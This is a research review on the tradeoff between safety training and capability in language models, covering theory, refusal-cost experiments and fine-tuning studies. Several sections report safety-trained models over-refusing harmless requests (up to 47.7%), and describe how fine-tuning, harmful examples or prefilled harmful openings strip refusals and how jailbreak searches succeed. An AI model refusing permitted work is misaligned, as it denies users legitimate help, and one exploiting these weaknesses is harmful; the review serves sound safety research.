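*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for how much RLVR, the reinforcement learning that builds reasoning models, changes a model's safety. It treats an answer as the result of choosing a path, such as a line of reasoning. For a given prompt, before RLVR, the model takes path r with probability p(r), and that path has a fixed chance g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed chance s(r) of being safe.

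Training looks for new path probabilities q that maximise

Σ q(r) · g(r) − β · KL(q ‖ p),

where β is again the price of moving away from the starting model. Let w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), and let E[w] be its average under the starting model. Define p*(r) = p(r) · w(r) / E[w]. With some rearranging, the quantity to maximise becomes

β · log E[w] − β · KL(q ‖ p*).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is q = p*. Ideal training therefore multiplies the probability of each path by w and rescales the results to add up to 1.

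The new average safety is therefore E[s · w] / E[w]. By the definition of covariance, E[s · w] equals E[s] · E[w] + Cov(s, w). Subtracting the old average, E[s], gives

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w].

Cho and colleagues state |Cov(s, w)| / E[w] as an upper bound on the size of the change in safety, but their proof shows that the change is exactly this size. Safety falls if unsafe paths earn more reward, rises if safe paths do, and stays the same if reward and safety are unrelated.

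Suppose a model takes one safe path with probability 0.8 and one unsafe path with probability 0.2, and β is 1. If both paths succeed equally often, w is the same for both, so the covariance is zero and safety stays at 0.8. If only the unsafe path earns the reward, w is 1 for the safe path and e, about 2.718, for the unsafe one. E[w] is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.718, or about 1.344, and the covariance is about −0.275. Safety drops by 0.275/1.344, or about 0.205, to about 0.595.

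With a smaller β, the same reward lowers the safe path's probability much further. At β = 0.1, w for the unsafe path is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the safe path's probability falls to roughly 0.0002. Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model and 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter one. At 0.001, an advantage of one percentage point in success multiplies the relative odds of the unsafe path by e¹⁰, so the formula would allow an almost total loss of safety.

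A second, worst-case bound is no more reassuring. It limits the change in safety to the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of how far the path probabilities have moved. In the example with β = 1, the bound is about 0.51, while the true change is 0.205. With β = 0.1, the bound is about 2, which rules out nothing because safety can change by at most 1. Cho and colleagues also report experiments in which RLVR left safety largely intact, but their KL penalty was too weak to explain that result. Real training also stops well before the ideal solution the formula describes.

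A more basic limitation is that the formula applies to each prompt separately. On a geometry problem, nearly every path is safe, so s hardly varies and the covariance is close to zero. This implies that training on geometry won't make answers to geometry problems dangerous. But the worry is that it will change the answers to harmful requests, which the formula doesn't cover.

When harmful requests are not among the training prompts, the theory can neither predict safety forgetting nor rule it out. The KL penalty is an average over training prompts, so the objective does not penalize changes to the model's answers to other prompts. A solution that leaves every refusal unchanged therefore gets the same score as one that abandons them all. The proof finds the best answers to each prompt independently, as if the model had separate weights for every prompt. In a real network the weights are shared,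 and they determine which solution it ends up near.

### An argument that safe AI is impossible

Yao (2025) makes the much broader claim in *The Alignment Trap* that highly capable AI trained by machine learning cannot be made safe. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot list every rule for behaving well in the world, yet they would need that list to produce training examples that cover the rules and teach a model to be safe. Yao supports this with five families of theorems, on how rare safe systems are, how hard they are to check, how much data safety requires, how much memory it requires, and how training for capability affects safety.

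Language models learned English from an incomplete set of examples, even though nobody can list every rule of English usage. The opening argument would wrongly rule this out. Machine learning generalises imperfectly from incomplete examples, and jailbreaks exploit the imperfections. That is a reason to expect some failures at any level of capability, but it doesn't show that failures must become more common as capability grows.

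Only the last family of theorems bears directly on the tradeoff. Yao asserts that in highly capable models, the gradients for capability and safety generally point in opposing directions, so a step that improves one tends to harm the other. In a short supporting sketch, Yao writes that capability comes from smoothing over broad patterns, while safety requires sharp exceptions, which smoothing wears away. Safety forgetting could plausibly happen this way, but the sketch contains no calculation and does not define the two gradients precisely enough to measure them.

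Even if the claim is true, a developer could still improve both capability and safety. Suppose the two gradients are 120 degrees apart, so that a small step along either one makes the other objective worse. A small step in the direction halfway between them is 60 degrees from each gradient and improves each objective at half its maximum rate. Some small step will improve both objectives unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. Training on capability alone would never follow the halfway direction, but a developer could follow it by adding safety data.

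Yao's geometric theorem states that safe models have measure zero, so randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of producing one. According to the proof sketch, a tiny change to the weights can make a model unsafe if it is on the boundary between safe and unsafe. That is true, but it doesn't rule out safe models further from the boundary, which small changes would not make unsafe. In Yao's simulation of 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372% had a probability of harm below the chosen threshold of 1%, so safe policies were rare but not absent. Training also routinely finds models that can write a sentence, even though random weights almost never produce one, so the rarity of safe models among random weights doesn't show that training can't find them.

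Another result assumes that exactly one of all possible behaviours is safe. With four yes-or-no inputs, that is one behaviour in 65,536, and the fraction shrinks rapidly as inputs are added. But real requests usually have many acceptable answers. A chatbot can refuse a request for a poison, or explain a theorem, in thousands of different wordings.

The result on checking safety is more relevant to jailbreaks. Yao argues that proving a model safe on every possible input is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Yao also points out that for any finite set of tests, some model passes them all and fails on another input. But the difficulty of proving a model safe does not imply that the model is unsafe or that making it safer would reduce its capability.

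Yao's standard is also stricter than the one in the claim about jailbreaks. Yao takes safety to mean a guarantee against catastrophic harm on every input, and argues that society will demand error rates close to zero as AI becomes more powerful. If no model, weak or strong, could get its attack success rate below 1%, perfect safety would be impossible, but a more capable model could still be as safe as a less capable one, so there would be no tradeoff.

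### What a theorem could settle

A proof that the tradeoff is unavoidable would have to show that A*(c, r), the lowest achievable attack success rate, rises with capability c. None of the results above does this for language models. Springer and colleagues come closest to proving harm, but their result covers only training that ignores safety.

A theorem showing that the tradeoff is unavoidable would need exact definitions of capability, harm and the allowed attacks, and the answer could depend on those definitions. If capability includes giving correct answers to dangerous questions, refusing those questions lowers it by definition. If capability means mathematics and harmless programming, there is no such conflict, and a proof would have to rest on limits to what one network can learn or store.

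A theorem could instead show that a capable and robust model exists. That would refute the claim that the tradeoff is unavoidable, but developers might still have no practical way to find such a model. For example, Yang and colleagues' perfect image classifier exists in theory, but the networks they trained lost accuracy as they gained robustness.

For now, the theory is most useful for deciding what experiments should measure: whether safety data and task data give conflicting answers to similar prompts, whether rewards favour unsafe answers, and whether training on one task changes the weights that control refusals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, similarly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a tradeoff is unavoidable.

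## Experiments that add safety training and measure capability

In 2025, researchers tested reasoning models before and after safety training and found that the models were much less capable afterward. Later methods restored most of the lost capability, and in a few cases all of it, at least on the tests the researchers chose.

### Averaging the weights after RLHF

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked how preference training changed the abilities of OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers first trained the model to follow instructions, then trained it with Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. As the reward rose,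 performance on reading comprehension and translation from French fell steadily. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

The researchers tried several known remedies for forgetting, such as stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, and LoRA. Each one preserved more of the old abilities but reduced the reward. A very simple method gave a better compromise than nearly all the others. If θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and θ for the weights after it, the averaged model has weights

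(1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ,

where α is between 0 and 1. This takes no further training, so a developer can try many values of α cheaply. Averaging also did better on translation and common sense than mixing in pretraining data, the remedy OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Mixing did better on reading comprehension.

Averaging only the first eight of the network's 26 layers raised both the reward and the scores on the old tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that early layers handle basic language features that both kinds of task need. They then divided the network into three parts and gave each its own α. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, from 8.1% to 9.3%. The averaged model was better on every measure, so at least part of the original model's loss was avoidable,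 though the researchers say their method did not fully eliminate the tax. Their reward combined helpfulness with harmlessness, so the experiment cannot isolate how much capability was lost by teaching refusals.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on safety data alone. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on worked examples of reasoning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on each of two safety datasets, making five passes through the data. Each dataset contained 1,000 harmful questions.

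In DirectRefusal, which the researchers built, the model's reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before it refuses. To measure safety, the researchers asked 1,000 new harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection and used a moderation model to judge the answers. They measured capability with AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems).

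| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain halved harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 7 points. Huang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way.

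Their results on two other 32-billion-parameter models make that conclusion doubtful. With LIMO, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. That 8-point loss can't be a tradeoff for safety, because the model didn't become safer. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by only 1 point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. DirectRefusal lowered that model's accuracy by 15 points and reduced harmful answers to 6.3%. The amount of capability lost for each gain in safety therefore depended heavily on the model and the data.

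Huang and colleagues also didn't train a control copy of the model on neutral data, so some of the capability loss may come from fine-tuning on any data at these settings. The safety comparison probably favours DirectRefusal, because its training questions came from the same collection as the test questions.

### Text unlike the model's own

A DeepSeek model had written the reasoning in SafeChain, and Huang and colleagues guessed that this was why SafeChain did so little damage to their DeepSeek model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having the model they were training restate each safety example in its own words. They kept the original text when the new version ran past 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or commented on the task instead of doing it. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting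 examples with the same settings as before.

The safety training used three datasets: DirectRefusal; STAR-1, about 1,000 examples that reason from written safety policies; and R1-ACT, whose examples follow a fixed three-step check. Before this training, the model, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to an average of 38.3% of harmful requests across three safety tests.

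| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the examples recovered 3 to 30 points of reasoning accuracy but still left the model 9 to 16 points below its starting level. In another test, the researchers used 600 examples throughout and increased the share that were rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten, and the trained model's solutions to mathematics problems became more like the original model's.

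This is good evidence that the wording of safety data matters, but rewriting changes the data's familiarity and also replaces DirectRefusal's single fixed sentence with longer, more varied text. The two datasets with the most rigid formats, DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, gained by far the most from rewriting, so repetition may have caused much of the damage.

Some of the lost accuracy may be over-refusal. After training on the original DirectRefusal data, the model failed to properly answer about half of XSTest's safe questions, all of which it had answered before. It relied heavily on stock phrases from its training data, which Xie and colleagues think also explains why its answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with the original model's. If so, the model sometimes declined problems it could still solve.

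In a side experiment, Xie and colleagues eliminated the measured loss in reasoning accuracy. They trained s1.1-7B on rewritten DirectRefusal data using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory, and a learning rate (the size of each training step) one-fifth as large. Average reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the starting 57.8%, and safety reached 98.7%. This result covers one model and one dataset. Training on the original text with the same method left all three safety scores unchanged, so it may hardly have affected the model. Still, the result with rewritten data shows that the 9-point loss from DirectRefusal in the table was avoidable on these measures.

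### Removing part of each update

Developers can also leave the safety data alone and change the training step. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* does this with gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. The method computes one gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples that test truthfulness. From these it derives two perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂, and removes them from the safety gradient g:

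g − ⟨g, u₁⟩ u₁ − ⟨g, u₂⟩ u₂.

Here ⟨g, u₁⟩ measures how far g points along u₁. To a first approximation, a small step along what remains of g leaves the loss on both sets of general examples unchanged. This approximation becomes less accurate as the weights change, so the method recomputes the directions every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 steps in SFT.

The experiments used chat models and 10,000 safety examples. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary SFT raised the StrongREJECT safety score from 44.8 to 90.5 but lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 64.3 to 57.3. With the gradient method, the safety score was 87.4 and the IFEval score was 63.0. Averaging the weights from before and after training gave a similar IFEval score, 61.7, but a safety score of only 66.7. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the training data did worse than the gradient method on both tests,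 scoring 53.4 on IFEval and 70.4 for safety. The gradient method recovered less of the IFEval loss for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, whose score fell from 67.3 to 57.1 with ordinary SFT and to 60.3 with the gradient method. It also recovered almost none of the Qwen model's loss on AdvGLUE, a test of understanding deliberately altered text, where the score fell from 77.6 to 69.5 with ordinary SFT and to 69.7 with the gradient method.

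The paper also gives a summary score, the average percentage change over ten tests of safety and capability. For Qwen with SFT, this was 39.1% with the gradient method and 33.9% without it. The gradient method's lead comes entirely from SimpleQA, a trivia test on which the original model scored only 3.3%. Its score fell to 0.8% with ordinary SFT and rose to 3.6% with the gradient method. Because the original score was so low, this gap of under 3 points produces a large gap in percentage change. Without SimpleQA, the summary score is 42.5% with the gradient method and 46.2% without it. The paper rightly treats the individual scores as its main evidence. They show that the gradient method recovers most of the loss on some tests, with a small drop in safety.

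### Reinforcement learning instead of examples

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of unfamiliar text, because the model trains on answers it has written itself. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT, using the same STAR-1 prompts for both. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. AttaQ and AIR-Bench are safety tests scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer.

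| Model | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | MATH-500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 92.0% | 46.3% | 30.5% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 91.8% | 46.9% | 31.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 92.3% | 49.5% | 32.1% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning beat the original on all six tests. The same method raised Qwen3-8B's safety scores from 0.73 to 0.81 and from 0.40 to 0.58. Its GPQA accuracy fell by about 1 point, while its mathematics scores stayed level or improved. These two models lost hardly any general performance, whereas Wang and colleagues had written a few months earlier that a slight loss remained even with the remedies they reviewed.

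In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the average of the four reasoning scores was 54.5% both before and after SFT on STAR-1, but Xie and colleagues' model lost 17 points after SFT on the same dataset. The loss from safety training therefore depends on the setup. Jia and colleagues used a learning rate one-tenth as large, and their model was closely related to DeepSeek-R1, which had produced STAR-1's reasoning. They also allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens in testing, compared with 5,000 in Xie and colleagues' tests. Neither study varied these differences one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most.

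Poor data can also harm both safety and capability. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on SafeChain lowered its AttaQ safety score from 0.73 to 0.49 and its AIME24 accuracy from 74.2% to 67.6%.

Jia and colleagues tried to explain the advantage of reinforcement learning by measuring how uncertain the DeepSeek model was about its next word. They measured this at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a line of reasoning can change course. On AIME24 problems, average uncertainty was 3.12 bits before safety training, 2.73 after SFT and 3.00 after reinforcement learning. They inferred that SFT makes a model explore fewer solutions. However, the SFT model was slightly more accurate than the original on AIME24, so lower uncertainty did not hurt it on those problems.

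### Reinforcement learning with protected reasoning

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with gradient correction. The model first learns from 100 examples to use its reasoning to assess how dangerous a request is. It then trains on harmful requests mixed with mathematics, code and other tasks. A language model grades each response to a harmful request on whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether any part of the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers safe help.

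At each step, the method compares the safety gradient g_s with the reasoning gradient g_r. If they conflict, meaning that ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, it replaces g_s with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r.

If both gradients have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is −½ and the corrected safety gradient is g_s + ½g_r, which is perpendicular to g_r and about 87% as long as g_s. If the gradients don't conflict, the method leaves g_s unchanged, so it keeps any part of a safety update that also helps reasoning.

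Sun and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the safety tax. Their proof shows that, to a first approximation, no step harms performance on the reasoning tasks used in training. Curvature in the loss can still cause harm, and their bound on that harm grows with the square of the learning rate. The proof does not cover abilities outside the training tasks.

The three models tested were reasoning models that DeepSeek had made from smaller networks. In the table, capability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, and safety is the average of eight scores, several of them on disguised requests.

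| Model size | Capability before | Capability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

After SFT on STAR-1, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.5 for capability and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 68.7, so SAVeR² clearly reduced the loss of capability. Correcting the gradients helped modestly. Without the correction, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 instead of 93.1%, and it was no safer. Particular skills can also decline more than the average suggests, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the coding test LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

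SAVeR²'s safety training may have reduced capability even though scores stayed level, because gains from the mathematics and code in its training could have offset the loss. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on the mathematics and code alone.

Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On a test that covers reasoning as well as answers, the share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the score for safe reasoning rose from 38.0 to 73.0. Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell slightly, from 86.6% to 85.3%, but MMLU is the only capability test in their main comparison for this model.

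### Over-refusal, model size and stronger attacks

SAVeR² increased over-refusal much more. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests on three tests designed to provoke needless refusals. Afterwards it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced the rate to 22.3%, but also lowered the average safety score on two tests from 99.0% to 96.1%. The capability table above appears to describe the version trained without those harmless requests, because its scores on both safety tests match the table's. The model that kept its skill in mathematics is therefore probably the one that refused 47.7% of harmless requests.

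Even so, better training also improved this tradeoff. The SAVeR² version trained with harmless requests refused fewer harmless requests and scored higher for safety than the model fine-tuned on STAR-1, which refused 35.0% and scored 94.3%. Jia and colleagues' two safety tests score only answers to harmful requests, so they would not reveal a rise in over-refusal.

Apart from the 671-billion-parameter run, these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 7 or 8 billion. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that crude safety training reduces larger models' capability less. On the three reasoning tests given to both sizes of s1.1, training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 47 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 26. With rewritten data, both lost about 9 points. However, the larger model gave safe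 answers to only 82.0% of the disguised requests in a test called WildJailbreak after training on the rewritten data, compared with 91.6% after training on the original data. The rewriting may therefore have traded some safety for better reasoning.

Most of the safety tests were easy compared with a real attack. Huang and colleagues used only plain harmful requests, and Jia and colleagues say they ran no targeted adversarial attacks. Sun and colleagues used two published jailbreak methods, and after safety training their 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers at least 99% of the time. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacks barely worked better than plain requests even before safety training, when the model gave safe answers to 52% of plain requests and to 49% and 50% of disguised ones.

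*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* includes a harder test, an automated attack that searches for text effective against the particular model. The attack succeeded 82% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 32% after ordinary SFT and 26% after SFT with the gradient method. After DPO, it succeeded 54% of the time without the method and 24% with it. Protecting general ability did not make the model easier to jailbreak in this test, but about a quarter of the attacks still worked against the models trained with the method. The paper recommends testing against more adaptive attacks and against attacks spread over several messages.

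## Fine-tuning on harmless tasks and the loss of refusals

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model for their own tasks, such as summarising customer calls. The training examples contain no harmful requests and usually no refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that such fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to.

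They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch (one pass through the data). Two of their datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, are general collections of instructions with helpful answers. A third, LLaVA-Instruct, trains a model to talk about images. They then sent 330 plain harmful requests to each model, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. The unsafe rates below count only answers that scored 5.

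| Model | Fine-tuning data | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on 100 deliberately harmful examples weakened refusals far more than fine-tuning on harmless data, raising the unsafe rate to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama. With harmless data, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the loss of refusals, but extra epochs did not necessarily increase it.

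Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes for the loss of refusals. The model may forget its safety training during fine-tuning, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training for one weakens the other. Forgetting should be preventable without giving up the new skill, but a conflict would mean a tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### The first few words of an answer

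A later paper with the same lead author, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), proposes a mechanism. It argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. In the paper's tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in reply to 96.1% of harmful requests. The raw pretrained model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Instructions for a crime rarely follow those words in ordinary text, so a model can learn from pretraining alone to continue them with a refusal.

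The researchers also compared the chat model with the raw one, token by token, on harmful answers that another model had written. The two models' predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. When its answer began with the first five tokens of a harmful one, the chat model completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time.

Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

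Harmless fine-tuning can disturb these openings. A chat model is likely to start an ordinary answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in many task datasets go straight to the answer, so the model gives their first tokens low probability. The training loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9. The first tokens therefore produce unusually large updates, which may also disrupt the model's refusal openings.

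Most of the damage came in the first ten training steps, which fits this account. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Samsum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, and on a dataset that turns questions into SQL database queries. After ten steps, the unsafe rate had risen from 1.5% to 22.1% with Samsum and 13.6% with SQL. After more than 600 steps, it was 25.5% and 14.9%. Springer and colleagues' theorem assumes that the first steps avoid the weights on which safety depends, and that assumption is probably false here.

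If large early steps cause the loss, smaller ones should prevent it, so the researchers tried a warm-up, which raises the learning rate from near zero to its full value over the first ten steps. They also tried starting from a version of the model with deeper safety training. They made this version by training the model on 256 harmful requests to return to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To preserve its usefulness, they mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the model's original answers. The table includes a third task, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

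| Task | Unsafe rate, standard | Unsafe rate, warm-up | Unsafe rate, deeper start | Task score, standard | Task score, warm-up | Task score, deeper start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 51.7 | 51.9 | 52.4 |
| SQL | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 41.7 | 41.6 | 42.0 |

Both changes removed most of the damage from Samsum and SQL, and neither lowered a task score by more than 0.1 points. By the dominance test, most of the original loss was avoidable, and the warm-up needed no safety data. Deeper safety training slightly lowered the model's win rate in a general comparison of answers, from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also reduced the success rate of an automated search for jailbreaks on the 330 requests, from 36.5% for the original model to 18.4%.

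Qi and colleagues also designed a training loss that protects the first five tokens. It multiplies the usual update for token t by

2σ(β · (log p₀ − log p)),

where p₀ is the original model's probability for that token and p is the current one. A large β holds the model close to its starting point. If fine-tuning has doubled a token's probability, the multiplier is 0.4 with β = 2 and about 0.97 with β = 0.1, so the researchers used larger values for the first five tokens than for the rest. At the very start p equals p₀ and the multiplier is 1, which leaves the first steps unrestrained. The method therefore needs a warm-up too. Without one, the unsafe rate after Samsum was 23.1%, as bad as with standard training. With one it was 3.2%, barely better than the warm-up alone, and on GSM8K the method lowered accuracy to 37.4%. The special loss is much more valuable against deliberately harmful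 training data, where a warm-up by itself often did little.

Fine-tuning on the same three tasks barely reduced the safety of Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, whose unsafe rate rose from 1.8% to at most 2.9% under standard training. The researchers used a learning rate a quarter as large for Gemma, so the difference may come from the training settings rather than the model.

Later work has found other ways to deepen safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages. Averaged over three models, this suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

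### Four small models and 1,840 requests

Results from one or two models at a few settings may not hold for others. In June 2026, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues published a much broader set of experiments in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion. Besides Alpaca and GSM8K, they trained on multiple-choice questions from school science (ARC), harder science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k), and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). For each model and dataset, they tried four adapter settings, which varied the number of added weights and the layers that received them. They saved a copy after each of five epochs, for a total of 400 fine-tuned models.

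A program can check the answers in every dataset except Alpaca, so the researchers could choose the most accurate copy, as a company probably would. They tested safety with 1,840 plain harmful requests from several existing collections, including the unsafe half of XSTest, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses.

Safety generally fell during the first two epochs and then improved. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model started with an unsafe rate of 27.0%, and fine-tuning made it safer. Only the smallest model became less safe on average. Accuracy on the tasks usually peaked in the last epoch, so a developer who picked the most accurate checkpoint would mostly avoid the epochs when the model was least safe.

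After fine-tuning on GSM8K, for example, the most accurate version of the larger Llama model solved 68.5% of the mathematics problems, up from 45.9%, but its unsafe rate rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. After fine-tuning on Science10k, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 74.1%, and the unsafe rate fell to 3.6%.

The researchers don't know why safety recovered. One possibility is that long fine-tuning makes a model worse at answering harmful requests, as Qi and colleagues suspected in the 2023 experiments. The 2026 experiments also used a warm-up over the first 5% of training, which may help explain why they found less damage than the earlier ones.

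Some of the answers counted as unsafe were harmless. Models trained on ARC and BoolQ learned to answer everything with a single letter or word. When a user asked for help destroying the evidence of a murder, a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked the reply unsafe. The smaller Qwen model's unsafe rate after ARC was 48.7%, but many of the answers counted as unsafe were single characters that gave no useful help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model. In their results, the smaller Qwen model's measured unsafe rate tended to rise with the perplexity of its answers.

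The choice of test could reverse the conclusion. After training on GSM8K, the larger Llama model looked clearly safer than the original on one collection of harmful requests and less safe on another. The results also depended on the judge. When the researchers trained the smallest model on Alpaca, Llama Guard flagged fewer harmful answers in the fifth epoch than in the first, but a second judge, which checked whether the model had complied with the request, detected more compliance. Both trends may be accurate, because a model can comply in a harmless way, for instance by giving general information.

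These results are good evidence that harmless fine-tuning need not make an 8-billion-parameter model much more likely to answer plain harmful requests. They provide little evidence about jailbreaks, because the test included none of the attacks from the 2024 experiments.

### Projecting updates onto a safety subspace

SafeLoRA tries to repair a model after fine-tuning. It requires no safety data, only the weights of the chat model and of the raw model it came from. As Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, describe it, the method first subtracts the raw weights from the chat weights in each layer. The result, V, shows how chat and safety training changed that layer. The method then projects the fine-tuning update ΔW onto the space defined by V:

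V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ · ΔW.

The method keeps the original update unless the similarity between its direction and that of the projected update is below a threshold, in which case it uses the projected update. The idea is that an update unlike anything in the chat training is probably the one harming safety.

Hsu and colleagues found that a faster formula, VVᵀ/‖V‖, often worked better. Unlike a true projection, it also rescales the update. For example, if a layer had a single weight and chat training had moved it by 0.01, the exact formula would leave any update to that weight unchanged, while the faster one would shrink it to 1% of its size. Some of SafeLoRA's benefit may therefore come from partly undoing the fine-tuning in the layers it changes. V also contains everything else the model learned in chat training, such as following instructions. The method also depends on safety having a linear subspace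 of its own, which *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes.

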